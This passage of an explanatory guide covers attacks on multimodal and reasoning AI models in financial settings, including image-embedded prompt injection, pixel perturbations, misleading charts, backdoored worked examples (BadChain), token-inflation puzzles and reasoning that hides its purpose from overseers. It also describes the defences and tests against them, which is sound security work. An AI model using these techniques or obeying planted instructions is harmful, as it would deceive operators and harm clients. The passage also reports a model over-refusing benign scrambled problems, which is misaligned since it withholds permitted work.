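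|---|---|---|
| Instructions written in an image | Small print in the chart tells the assistant to recommend the share | Pass on only the chart's labels and values; limit what the assistant can do |
| Faint pixel changes | The chart looks normal, but the model answers a different question | Combine the answers from several partly masked copies; redraw the chart |
| Misleading design | The figures are correct, but the axis starts at $95 million | Recompute the claim from the data table |

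### Instructions written inside an image

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one line of text at the top of a document image could make a model do something its user had not asked for. The test used 100 document images, each with an ordinary question about its contents. A second language model rewrote the line in up to 50 rounds, using the target model's answers to improve it.

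The attack made Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 carry out the exact action the attacker chose in 47% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. It also extracted private details from the operator's instructions in 90% of cases for Claude and 99% for the other two, even though those instructions told the models to keep the details secret.

The attacks on Claude and GPT-5.5 succeeded mostly because the line was rewritten. The first version triggered the action in only 4% of cases for Claude and 6% for GPT-5.5. An attacker who plants a line in a company report never sees the assistant's answer, but can develop the line on another model. Lines developed against Claude Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

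Images can also strengthen an attack that fails as text. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an agent whose standing instructions warn it not to obey outside messages. Text-only attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 in this simulation, but attacks that combined text with an image succeeded in 90% of cases. An operator who tested text and images separately would have underestimated the risk.

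*Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) recommends replacing the image with a cleaned text description that covers only what is needed to answer the question. For the Pellow chart, a separate model could extract the axis labels and bar values, and a program could reject anything else. An instruction is hard to fit into a list of years and sales figures, but the extracting model can still be deceived, so it should not be able to access client data or place orders.

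The same paper notes that an attacker who blends text into the background makes it less visible to people but also harder for the model to read and follow.

### Showing untrusted text as a picture

Models obey instructions in images less readily than instructions in text. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one as a picture of text. Each model nearly always followed either instruction when it appeared alone. When both appeared together, the models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the picture.

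Zhang and colleagues turned this preference into a defence:

1. The operator's instructions and the user's question stay as text.
2. Software draws every outside document or search result as black letters on a white background, without removing or rewriting anything.
3. The picture replaces the original text in the prompt. Long documents become several numbered pages.
4. The model reads the words in the picture and answers the question.

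The software draws all search results and other tool outputs this way, because it usually cannot tell which of them an attacker controls.

The researchers tested ten models on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, a model answers questions about a document that contains a planted instruction, such as one to transfer money or buy shares. In the AgentDojo tasks, such instructions appear in what an agent reads as it works. The researchers tried seven fixed attacks on each case and counted the attack as successful if any of the seven worked.

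They then ran a harder test on six of the models, using AgentDojo's banking tasks. One automated attacker learned short additions to an existing attack by trial and error, and another searched for complete new attacks. Seven human experts also spent 144 hours attacking four of the models, which cost about $20,000. The researchers replayed all these attacks against all six models. Each cell below gives the attack success rate with ordinary text, then with pictures.

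| Model | DirectInject | AgentDojo | AgentDojo banking, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0% | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0% | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% → 0% | 14.6% → 0% | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
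| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% → 58.9% | 60.8% → 22.3% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% → 64.3% | 32.3% → 23.8% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 83.1% → 41.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100% → 97.8% |

The defence never made a model easier to attack, but how much it helped depended heavily on the model. Adaptive attacks still defeated Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite almost every time. The defence helped the two strongest models only slightly. In the human experts' tests of 42 cases, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in eight cases with text and seven with pictures, and attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in six with text and five with pictures.

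The largest improvement was for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the set-up was unusual. No attack succeeded against this model under its default instructions, so the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification.

Chen's method was not among the three that produced these attacks. It succeeded against GPT-5.5 far more often than the pooled attacks did, though on different tasks and with up to 1,600 attempts per case. An operator who adopts the defence should therefore test it against attacks developed for images as well as those developed for text.

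### What the picture defence costs

Rendering text as images did little harm to performance on simple reading tasks. Without an attack, all ten models still answered every DirectInject document correctly, and the largest loss on AgentDojo was 9.2 percentage points. Under attack, the change on AgentDojo ranged from a loss of 14.4 points for Grok 4.3 to a gain of 9.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the attacks had distracted less.

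Performance fell more on tasks that need exact copying. On a test of repairing real software, where a single misread character can make an otherwise correct repair fail, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6's stayed at 65%.

Misread digits are the main concern in finance. In a separate copying test, Claude Haiku 4.5 miscopied about 7% of the words containing a digit, an @ sign or a web address, and GPT-5.5 miscopied about 3%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro miscopied none. Typical errors were miscounting zeros or repeating a group of digits in a long account number. A brokerage could keep its price feed as text, since a field containing only digits cannot carry an instruction.

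The defence also raised the cost of a task by 26% to 55% on two demanding benchmarks.

Models may become less resistant to attacks through pictures as their training changes. Developers mostly use text examples to teach models to follow instructions, and Zhang and colleagues believe this is why text carries more authority than pictures. When the researchers trained three models on harmless instructions shown as pictures, attacks through pictures became 13 to 19 percentage points more successful. Training models to operate a computer by looking at its screen could unintentionally have the same effect.

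The picture defence does not help when the untrusted material is already an image, like the Pellow chart. Converting a scanned report into ordinary text may also add risk, because models obey instructions more readily in text than in images. Extracting only the labels and values avoids this.

The defence also does not stop a false fact, such as the invented supermarket order, because the model can still read the document and use it as information. All the attacks in the study tried to trigger an unauthorised action, so the results do not apply to fabricated news.

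### Faint changes to the pixels

An attacker can also alter an image too slightly for a person to notice. CrossMPI, an attack developed by Yang and colleagues, uses such alterations to change how the model interprets the user's question without changing the question itself. In one test, the user asked about an everyday photograph, but the altered version made the model respond as if asked to name the animal in a picture of a sheep.

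The attack requires a model with downloadable parameters. The attacker calculates pixel changes that push this model's middle layers, where image and question combine, towards the state that the chosen question and picture would produce, then uses the altered image on a different model. Yang and colleagues limited the average change to about 6% of a pixel's brightness range.

The tests covered six open models: InstructBLIP, BLIP-2, BLIVA, Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of MiniGPT-4. Averaged over three sets of photographs, the attack succeeded in 66% of cases overall, but in only 21% on Qwen2.5-VL. These figures use whichever source model worked best against each target, and a real attacker might not know which one to choose.

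Commercial models seem harder to attack this way. Chen and colleagues tried three other methods that calculate pixel changes on public models. Two never worked on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the third succeeded in at most 10% of cases. These attacks had to make the model produce an exact action or reveal a private detail, which is harder than making it name a sheep. Even so, a brokerage that runs an open model has more reason to worry about faint pixel changes than one that rents a closed model.

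Yang and colleagues tested five defences against their attack. The table shows the attack's lowest and highest success rates with the defences in place, across five models and the three sets of photographs.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | Changes the image's size and adds a border | 4.9–38.8% |
| Random rotation | Turns the image slightly | 9.8–35.0% |
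| JPEG compression | Saves the image again with less fine detail | 5.9–24.5% |
| SmoothVLM | Combines the answers from randomly masked copies | 0–9.8% |
| DPS | Shows parts of the image and asks the model to correct its answer | 0–71.8% |

SmoothVLM did best in most cases because the attack's pixel changes have to work together, and masking removes some of them. The detector that forecasts from samples of a price history relies on the same principle. Resizing and rotation were weaker defenses, probably because Yang and colleagues had designed the attack to survive small changes of this kind but not masking.

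Masking could harm charts more than photographs, because a model can recognise a sheep with one leg hidden but cannot read a sales figure that the mask covers. An operator should therefore measure how many genuine charts the model misreads with masking on.

*Localize and Neutralize* (2026) proposes a more selective method. It finds and suppresses suspicious image vectors using the model's gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the image affects the answer. The method adds little computation but requires access to the model's parameters.

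Redrawing a chart from its data removes the pixels an attacker altered. The new chart may still be wrong if a model read the data from the altered image, because the attack may have changed the figures the model extracted. Taking the figures from the company's accounts avoids this problem.

### Shifting the model's internal state

Another group of defences leaves the image alone and corrects the model's internal state. They grew out of research on jailbreaks, where a model that refuses a harmful request in text often complies when an image accompanies it. The image shifts the model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer, and the defence subtracts a shift of a similar size:

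h′ = h − ‖Δh‖ × d

Here h is the activation at one layer, ‖Δh‖ is the size of the shift that a harmless image causes for the same request, and d is the direction in which the defence corrects it.

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, July 2026) compared five candidate defences on five open models, at three layers in each. Three used different directions in the model's activations: the average effect of adding an image, a direction linked to refusals in text, and the difference between harmful and harmless images. The fourth told the model to ignore the image. The fifth, a control, shifted the activations in a random direction.

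Subtracting the average effect of an image at one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 16% to 62%, while a random shift left it at 16%. Subtracting the average effect beat the random shift in 13 of the 15 settings, so the improvement does not come from merely disturbing the model.

No candidate was best overall. For each candidate, Yin and colleagues counted the settings in which no other candidate beat it on both refusals and ordinary accuracy. The instruction to ignore the image met this standard in nine settings, and the average-effect and harmful-image directions each met it in seven. A direction calculated for one model did not work on another, even when their activations had the same number of dimensions.

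The size of the benefit also depends on how refusals are counted. The main results rely on a list of typical refusal phrases. When a language model judged the answers, it counted many more of those given without the defense as refusals, and the average gain from the average-effect direction fell from 41 percentage points to 8.

Yin and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence and does not know the direction, the layer or the data used to calculate the direction. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew the direction could design an image that mostly avoids it, and they leave that test to future work. *AVERT* (2026) edits activations to defend against instructions carried by images. Its attacker knows all the parameters of the undefended model, but a tougher test would let the attacker practise on the defended model.

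The audit offers little guidance on the Pellow chart because it measures refusals and performance on general multiple-choice questions, not chart reading. Telling the assistant to ignore the image would stop it from answering the investor's question. A firm that rents a closed model cannot change its activations anyway.

### Charts that mislead with correct figures

Even if nobody has tampered with the Pellow page, the company may have drawn its chart to make growth look faster. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 misleading charts. The models averaged 26.4% correct answers, barely more than the 25.6% expected from guessing.

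Newer models do better but are still vulnerable. *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to choose chart design tricks that would lead readers to a particular wrong answer without changing the data. The tricks reduced the accuracy of 19 newer models by an average of 17.2 percentage points. They also deceived people in a study with 48 participants, where those who saw honest charts answered 88.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.9% for those who saw misleading ones.

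Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on misleading charts paired with the correct answers. Its accuracy on new misleading charts from the same source, PlotQA, rose from 41.7% to 52.2%. The table shows its accuracy on charts from PlotQA and two other sources, before and after training.

| Source of test charts | Truncated axis | Inverted axis | Honest charts |
|---|---|---|---|
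| PlotQA (used in training) | 25.8% → 68.9% | 34.2% → 53.9% | 76.6% → 65.8% |
| ChartQA | 19.4% → 19.1% | 55.9% → 41.0% | 91.8% → 80.1% |
| ChartX | 66.7% → 44.4% | 24.8% → 21.8% | 94.5% → 70.6% |

The training improved the model's answers for every trick on PlotQA but made them worse for nine of ten tricks on ChartX. The model's score also fell by 11 to 24 percentage points on charts without tricks, which are likely to be most of what a brokerage reads. The model probably learned features of the PlotQA charts instead of learning to check the axis on any chart. The experiment tested only one small model, and a larger one or more varied training charts might give better results.

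Changing the input has worked better than retraining the model. Tonglet and colleagues compared six defenses against misleading charts on three models. The most effective one extracts the data table from the chart and gives only the table to a language model. This raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 percentage points, but lowered it on non-misleading charts by up to 8.5 points because the extraction introduced errors. Redrawing the chart with standard settings produced smaller gains on two of the three models and did not significantly reduce accuracy on non-misleading charts.

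A stronger model may extract a chart's data more reliably. In *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,600 charts, arranged in pairs that show the same data once honestly and once misleadingly. Comparing a model's answers for the two charts separates the effect of the misleading design from ordinary misreading. Having Gemini 2.5 Pro base its answers on details extracted from the chart reduced its deception score, which measures that effect, from 0.099 to 0.024.

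### Recomputing a chart's claim

The most reliable check avoids reading the chart at all. Suppose Pellow's biscuit sales rose from $96 million to $100 million, and the chart's vertical axis starts at $95 million. The first bar is then one unit high and the second is five:

apparent ratio = (100 − 95) / (96 − 95) = 5

true ratio = 100 / 96 ≈ 1.04

Sales grew by about 4.2%, but the second bar is five times as tall as the first. The caption "Sales surge" seems to confirm the impression of large growth, but it comes from the same company as the chart, so it is not independent evidence.

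To catch the mistake, the operator can require the model to output its claim in a fixed form that gives the quantity, the two periods and the percentage change. An ordinary program then looks up both figures in Pellow's published accounts and calculates the change itself. If the output gives a 400% rise in sales, the program rejects the claim and replaces the figure with 4.2%. If the accounts do not contain the figures, the program can use values extracted from the chart, but it should mark the result as less certain.

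Checking only for axes that do not start at zero would produce many false alarms, because share-price charts often start well above zero for good reason.

The recalculation has to include periods that the chart leaves out. If Pellow's sales were $130 million three years ago, they have fallen 23% since then, even though the 4.2% rise in the chart is correct. A table copied from the chart would also omit that fall. Recalculation cannot detect false accounts either, because it would calculate a wrong growth rate from them.

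Few tests seem to cover misleading charts in finance. The charts in PlotQA come from sources such as the World Bank and government data, and those in ChartQA come from statistics sites and opinion surveys. *EvidenceLens* (2026) addresses the related task of auditing answers to financial questions, using a matrix of claims and evidence. A brokerage could build its own test by redrawing charts from the companies it covers, once honestly and once with a truncated axis, and comparing the assistant's answers to the same question.

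## Protecting step-by-step reasoning

Looking up a chart's figures in the accounts checks a single claim. Many financial questions take several steps, and an error in one step carries over into the next. Suppose a bank has lent money to Pellow Foods on the condition, known as a covenant, that the company's debt stays at or below 4.0 times its annual earnings. The bank's assistant reads that Pellow has debt of $420 million and earnings of $120 million, and calculates

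420 / 120 = 3.5

Pellow passes. If someone changes the earnings figure to $100 million before the assistant reads it, the calculation becomes

420 / 100 = 4.2

The assistant now reports a breach, which might allow the bank to demand its money back. The reasoning is correct both times.

### How written reasoning works

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its *chain of thought*, before it gives an answer. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, write this as

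P(q, z) = (yᵣ, yₐ)

Here q is the user's question, z is the outside material, yᵣ is the reasoning and yₐ is the answer. Each step becomes input for the next, so the model can store interim results and go back to correct a mistake, but one misleading sentence can also affect everything that follows.

| Manipulation | In the covenant review | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Earnings of 100 instead of 120 | Correct steps to a false conclusion |
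| Irrelevant sentence | A remark that Pellow owes $20 million of its debt to a foreign bank | The model subtracts 20 for no reason |
| Suggested answer | A note asking whether the ratio might be about 4.3 | The model gives up its own result |
| Pattern planted in worked examples | A template with an extra multiplication in some of its sample reviews | A wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears |
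| Material that prolongs reasoning | A long puzzle in a footnote | A correct answer at many times the usual cost |

### Irrelevant clauses and suggested answers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school maths questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. They then added clauses that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a small Llama model both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

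| Model | Accuracy without the clause | Accuracy with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Several models did not regain their accuracy when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, though some weaker models improved.

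A few of the clauses are ambiguous, so some of the loss may come from unclear questions. One question asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" part of the purchase, and a careful person might also think the donation matters.

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead a model on any maths problem. To save money, they had one language model develop the sentences against DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length, and then tried them on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The attack misled V3 on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of those altered problems also misled R1. People checked these 114 and found that only 60% kept their original meaning. A tester who skips this check may count a correct answer to a changed question as an error.

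For a further test on 225 problems, the researchers kept three sentences: general advice about saving money, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. R1's error rate was 1.5% without an attack. It answered 4.5% of the problems incorrectly with at least one of the three sentences.

That comparison may flatter the attack, because it gives the attacker three chances. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of error each time it answers, the chance of at least one error in three ordinary runs is already

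1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

The results for single sentences are more informative. The suggested answer doubled R1's error rate and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, while the fact about cats left it unchanged. Even the doubling is uncertain because there were so few errors in total.

### Patterns planted in worked examples

Operators often put solved examples in a prompt to show the model how to do a task. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an attacker can edit those examples. In the arithmetic tasks, the attacker changed some examples by adding an unusual phrase to the question and an extra step to the solution, which multiplied the result by 2.1. When a new question contained the phrase, the model usually added the same step.

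Across six sets of arithmetic, common-sense and word-puzzle questions, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on GPT-4 and 85.1% on the weaker GPT-3.5. A version that changed the examples' answers without adding a written step succeeded at most 18.3% of the time. Better models may be more vulnerable because they are better at following a demonstrated method. GPT-4 still answered ordinary questions about as accurately as before, so routine accuracy tests would not reveal the problem.

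The researchers tried to break the pattern by shuffling the steps within each example. On GSM8K, a standard set of school maths questions, this reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 97.0% to 37.7%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling all the words in the steps nearly eliminated the attack but reduced accuracy to 53.5%.

Controlling who can edit the examples is a better defence. The attacker in this study needs to supply the prompt, for instance by selling ready-made prompts, or intercept it. A bank can write its own examples, have a second person approve each change and compare the stored copy with what reaches the model. It also needs to know where a customised model came from. *DarkMind* (2025) describes attacks on such models that are triggered by an ordinary word or operation in the model's own reasoning, so searching the user's question for strange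 phrases would not find the trigger.

### Reasoning at needless length

Kumar and colleagues try to make a model use more tokens without changing its answer. They place a puzzle in a web page or document, along with a reason for the model to solve it before answering. The most effective puzzles have many small steps that the model can check and redo. Three reasoning models used an average of about 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku, more than twice as many as on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

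OpenAI's o1 normally wrote about 160 reasoning tokens when answering questions about short Wikipedia passages. When an attacker added a puzzle to the passage, it wrote 7,440, 46 times as many, and still answered every question correctly. On a set of factual questions with longer sources, it wrote 13 times as many tokens as normal. Users would notice at most a delay, but the application's operator would pay for the extra tokens. Three commercial and open filters for malicious prompts flagged none of the attacks, probably because a puzzle contains nothing forbidden.

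An attacker with access to a model's training can make it write more than it needs to when a prompt is worded in a particular style. In *BadThink* (2025), such wording made a tampered model write about five times as much on competition maths problems without changing its answers.

The most direct defence is to limit reasoning tokens. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the user's question alone, because an attacker could raise a limit that depends on the document. A covenant check needs one division and one comparison, so the bank can set a low limit and send any case that exceeds it to a person. An attacker could still prevent an automatic answer, but could no longer run up the bank's token bill.

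### Which weaknesses have shrunk

Some leading models now cope well with problems presented in unusual ways. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested models on competition maths problems rewritten in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or mixing two problems together, and told the models how to undo each change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by up to 54% for open models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

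These problems contain no false or misleading statements, so the results do not show that the same models would ignore a misleading clause. With the original clauses from Mirzadeh and colleagues, o1-preview lost about 15 percentage points and GPT-4o lost 32, which suggests that reasoning at length helps. *DAGGER* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Bengali maths problems. Reasoning models did best, but irrelevant information still lowered their scores by 14 to 20 points, and they used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models. Details about a related person or object caused the most errors. In a covenant review, the debt of Pellow's parent company could cause similar errors. The best model in the *DAGGER* test, Qwen3-8B, is small, so a flagship model would probably do better.

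Newer models are no better at resisting needless reasoning. In a revision of their paper that covers models up to mid-2026, Kumar and colleagues compared successive generations on the factual questions. O3-mini and GPT-5 both wrote about 560 reasoning tokens without an attack, but the puzzle increased this to 2,180 for o3-mini and 3,610 for GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 3,900 with the puzzle, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, each attacked question would cost almost 20 cents.

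### Removing irrelevant material and restating the problem

The first defence is for an application to have a second model read the retrieved text and keep only the parts relevant to the question. The second model can instead paraphrase the text, which may break up a planted puzzle while keeping the facts. Kumar and colleagues tested both on stories that require several steps of reasoning. Each cell gives the average number of reasoning tokens, then the accuracy.

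| Defence | Puzzle that fits any page | Puzzle written for that page |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 3,030; 0% | 450; 30% |
| Rewriting | 250; 50% | 820; 40% |

Without an attack or a defence, the model used 540 tokens and was right 60% of the time. Filtering failed completely against the general-purpose puzzle. The filter seems to have kept the puzzle, which came with a claim that it was essential, and dropped text the model needed. Rewriting worked better and requires one extra model call per document.

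The accuracy figures are questionable. In the same test, accuracy is 100% when the general-purpose puzzle is used against a model with no defence, which is higher than without an attack. The paper also gives two accuracy figures for filtering against the tailored puzzle, 30% in one place and 40% in another.

A filter also has to recognise irrelevant text, which the models failed to do with the kiwis. An operator that knows which text is unnecessary can mark it and tell the model to ignore it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests models this way on sums and maths problems. The attacker writes inside the marked section and tries, for example, to make the model answer 42. A bank can't mark Pellow's whole report this way, because it contains the debt and earnings figures.

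Restating the problem suits the covenant better. One call to the model produces a short list containing the question and each quantity with its unit and source page. A second call receives only that list and solves the problem. The list has no entry for the foreign bank, the suggested ratio or the puzzle. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) mentions a related method, chain-of-defensive-thought, in which the model explicitly checks its references as it reasons.

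Starting fresh in the second call may itself help. When Golikov and colleagues gave open models several unrelated maths problems in one prompt, accuracy on the last problem fell. In the models whose internals they examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers went to the earlier problems. A bank reviewing ten covenants should therefore use ten separate calls, at least with an open model.

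But restating can also introduce errors. If the first call lists the wrong earnings figure, the second cannot detect the mistake. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) tested 61 models on maths problems that they first had to extract from a story, and accuracy fell across open and commercial models. GPT-5's accuracy dropped by 26% on one set.

Developers can also use adversarial training against distractions, as *Seirênes* (2026) does by generating new ones while training proceeds.

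### Sampling several solutions

A model can reach different answers to the same question on different runs. The operator can therefore ask it to solve the problem several times and take the most common answer. If n solutions are independent and each is right with probability p, the chance that more than half of them are right is

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions out of n. With five solutions that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse, at 32%.

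In the BadChain study's tests without an attack, voting among ten solutions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.2% to 80.9% and GPT-4's from 91.2% to 94.7%. Generating ten solutions takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

Voting usually gave no protection against the planted pattern. In 41 of 48 combinations of model, task and trigger, the attack succeeded at least as often with voting as without it, because all ten solutions came from the same altered examples. Likewise, all ten covenant reviews would divide by the same false earnings figure.

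Voting should work better against a suggested answer that misleads a model only occasionally. Voting also multiplies the extra reasoning caused by a planted puzzle. For o1 on the factual questions, ten solutions under attack would take about 71,500 reasoning tokens, compared with 570 for a single solution without an attack.

### Having a second model check the steps

A second model can go through the solution line by line, checking whether each step follows from earlier ones and where each number comes from. This should catch the subtraction of the five small kiwis, since their size doesn't affect how many there are. It should also catch a multiplication by 2.1 if the question and the documents never mention 2.1. This check requires at least one more model call, and more if the checker examines each step separately.

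The checker is a language model too, so an attacker can try to influence its verdict. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked models that judge the quality of other models' answers. The attack fooled a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, up to 73.8% of the time. Having seven different models vote on the verdict reduced this to 19.3%, but required seven judgements for each answer. The judges in the thesis rated whole answers, so the rates for checking individual steps could differ.

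The voting formula explains only part of that gain. According to Maloyan, Gemma-3-4B was right less than half the time, so a committee of identical copies would not have helped. The improvement came from using models from different families, because a single attack is less likely to fool them all at once.

An operator can also give the checker only the list of quantities and the written steps. A hidden instruction in Pellow's report then reaches the checker only if the first model copied it into one of them. Because the checker cannot compare the list with the report, ordinary software should do so.

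### Translating the problem into code or logic

Software can check a calculation more reliably than a second model, provided that the problem can be written in a formal language. A model translates the question into code or logical statements, and an ordinary program executes the code or tests whether the conclusion follows. *DAGGER* proposes a version in which the model draws up a graph of quantities and operations for a program to calculate. For the covenant, the translation is

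debt = 420
earnings = 120
covenant met if debt / earnings ≤ 4.0

The checker confirms that 3.5 is within the limit and accepts the conclusion that Pellow passes. With earnings of 100, it confirms that 4.2 is above the limit and accepts the conclusion that Pellow is in breach. It accepts both because it tests whether the conclusion follows from the figures and has no information about whether the figures are true.

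The formal version does show which figures need protecting. With debt of 420, the result changes when earnings fall below

420 / 4.0 = 105

so an attacker would have to reduce the earnings figure by more than 12.5%. A borrower that really was in breach would have the opposite motive, and could hide the breach by raising its earnings from 100 to 120. Either way, the bank should compare the earnings figure with a copy of the audited accounts that the attacker could not have altered. This takes one extra lookup per figure, which costs far less than ten more solutions.

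Translation can also go wrong when every figure is true. Many loan agreements subtract a company's cash from its debt before calculating the ratio. If Pellow's earnings really were $100 million and it had $30 million in cash, the correct calculation would be

(420 − 30) / 100 = 3.9

and Pellow would pass. A translation that overlooked the cash would give 4.2 and report a breach, and the checker would accept it. Someone who wanted that result would not need to change any number, only to add a sentence that led the model to the wrong definition of debt. A model could also use a single quarter's earnings of $30 million, which would give a ratio of 14, or write "less than 4.0" where the agreement says "at most 4.0".

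Contradictions are another danger. Suppose one page gives earnings of 120, an altered page gives 100, and the translation records both as facts. In standard logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a checker could accept a proof that Pellow passes and another that it is in breach. The program should therefore test the premises for consistency first and stop if they conflict, which would also expose a clumsy alteration.

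A bank can avoid most translation errors because covenants rarely change. When it signs the loan, a lawyer and an analyst can write the formula once, using the agreement's definitions. Each quarter, the model then only has to find the figures, and the program applies the formula. This is impractical for open-ended questions, such as whether Pellow is well managed, which have no agreed formula.

### What a written rationale reveals

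Models sometimes mention the manipulation openly in their written steps. In one problem that Rajeev and colleagues tested, the correct length of a triangle's side was 61, but the attacker's sentence suggested 175. DeepSeek R1 ran into contradictions, wrote that the problem suggested an answer of around 175, and gave that answer. Software that looked for such remarks could have blocked it.

In another example from the same study, the attacker added the advice about saving money to a problem about a function. R1 left out a condition that it had applied without the advice, and got the answer wrong. One run is not enough to tell whether the advice caused the mistake, but the printed solution contains nothing about saving, so a reader would have no reason to suspect the advice.

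The planted multiplication in BadChain is easier to see. Xiang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the extra step appeared in the reasoning, so a rule requiring a source for every number could have flagged that step. An attacker who knew the rule might disguise the step as something routine, such as a currency conversion.

Operators may also miss an attack if they check only the final answer. In the OverThink attacks, the final answer looked normal, but the reasoning contained the solution to the puzzle and even a reminder not to mention it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users the full reasoning. Kumar and colleagues propose monitoring it but did not test this, and they cite research suggesting that models under pressure can write more cryptic reasoning.

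Even the full text of a model's reasoning is not a record of the calculations inside the network, as Sarfati and colleagues showed in a test that removed influential news articles. Models may also notice a problem without acting on it, and forecasters that noted conflicting articles still made confident predictions. A suspicious remark is therefore a good reason to hold a decision, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the decision is safe to release. Checking the rationale does not help detect a false premise such as "earnings were $100 million", because an honest review would contain the same statement if the figure were true.

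The length of the reasoning is a useful second signal, and an operator may be able to see the token count even when the text is hidden. On the Wikipedia questions, o1 averaged 160 reasoning tokens normally and 7,440 under attack, so a limit of 1,000 would separate the two. On murder mysteries, however, o1 wrote about 1,300 tokens without any attack, so each task needs its own limit. A length limit would also miss most of the irrelevant sentences, which doubled the length of R1's response in only 16% of cases.

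Rerunning the review without a suspicious sentence can reveal whether that sentence influenced the answer, even if the rationale never mentions it. The operator should run the review several times with and without the sentence, because the answer can also vary by chance.

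## Testing for unfair treatment

Rerunning a review without a suspicious sentence shows whether that sentence changed the answer. Similarly, a tester can check whether an applicant's sex or surname affected a decision by changing only that detail, running the application again and comparing the two decisions.

Unfair treatment here means giving a different answer for a reason that should not matter. It can affect a loan applicant, a company or a whole industry. For instance, an assistant might rate the same news worse for Pellow Foods than for a famous rival. It can happen without an attacker, but an attacker may be able to make it worse, and so may a defence that rejects more genuine material from some groups than from others.

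### Comparing matched applications

Suppose a bank is choosing between two assistants. It gives each assistant 1,000 past loan applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and changes nothing else.

| Decision | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Approved both times | 540 | 570 |
| Approved only as a man | 60 | 30 |
| Approved only as a woman | 60 | 0 |
| Denied both times | 340 | 400 |

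approval gap = (approved only as a man − approved only as a woman) / all pairs

changed decisions = (approved only as a man + approved only as a woman) / all pairs

The first assistant approves 60% of men and 60% of women, so its gap is zero, but it changes 12% of its decisions because of a name. The second changes only 3%, but every change goes against women, so its gap is 3 percentage points. Equal approval rates and few changed decisions are therefore separate requirements.

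*McNemar's test* shows whether the changes favour one group more than chance would explain. It uses only the pairs in which the decision changed:

(only as a man − only as a woman)² / (only as a man + only as a woman)

The result is 0 for the first assistant and 30 for the second. If an assistant were unbiased, its result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

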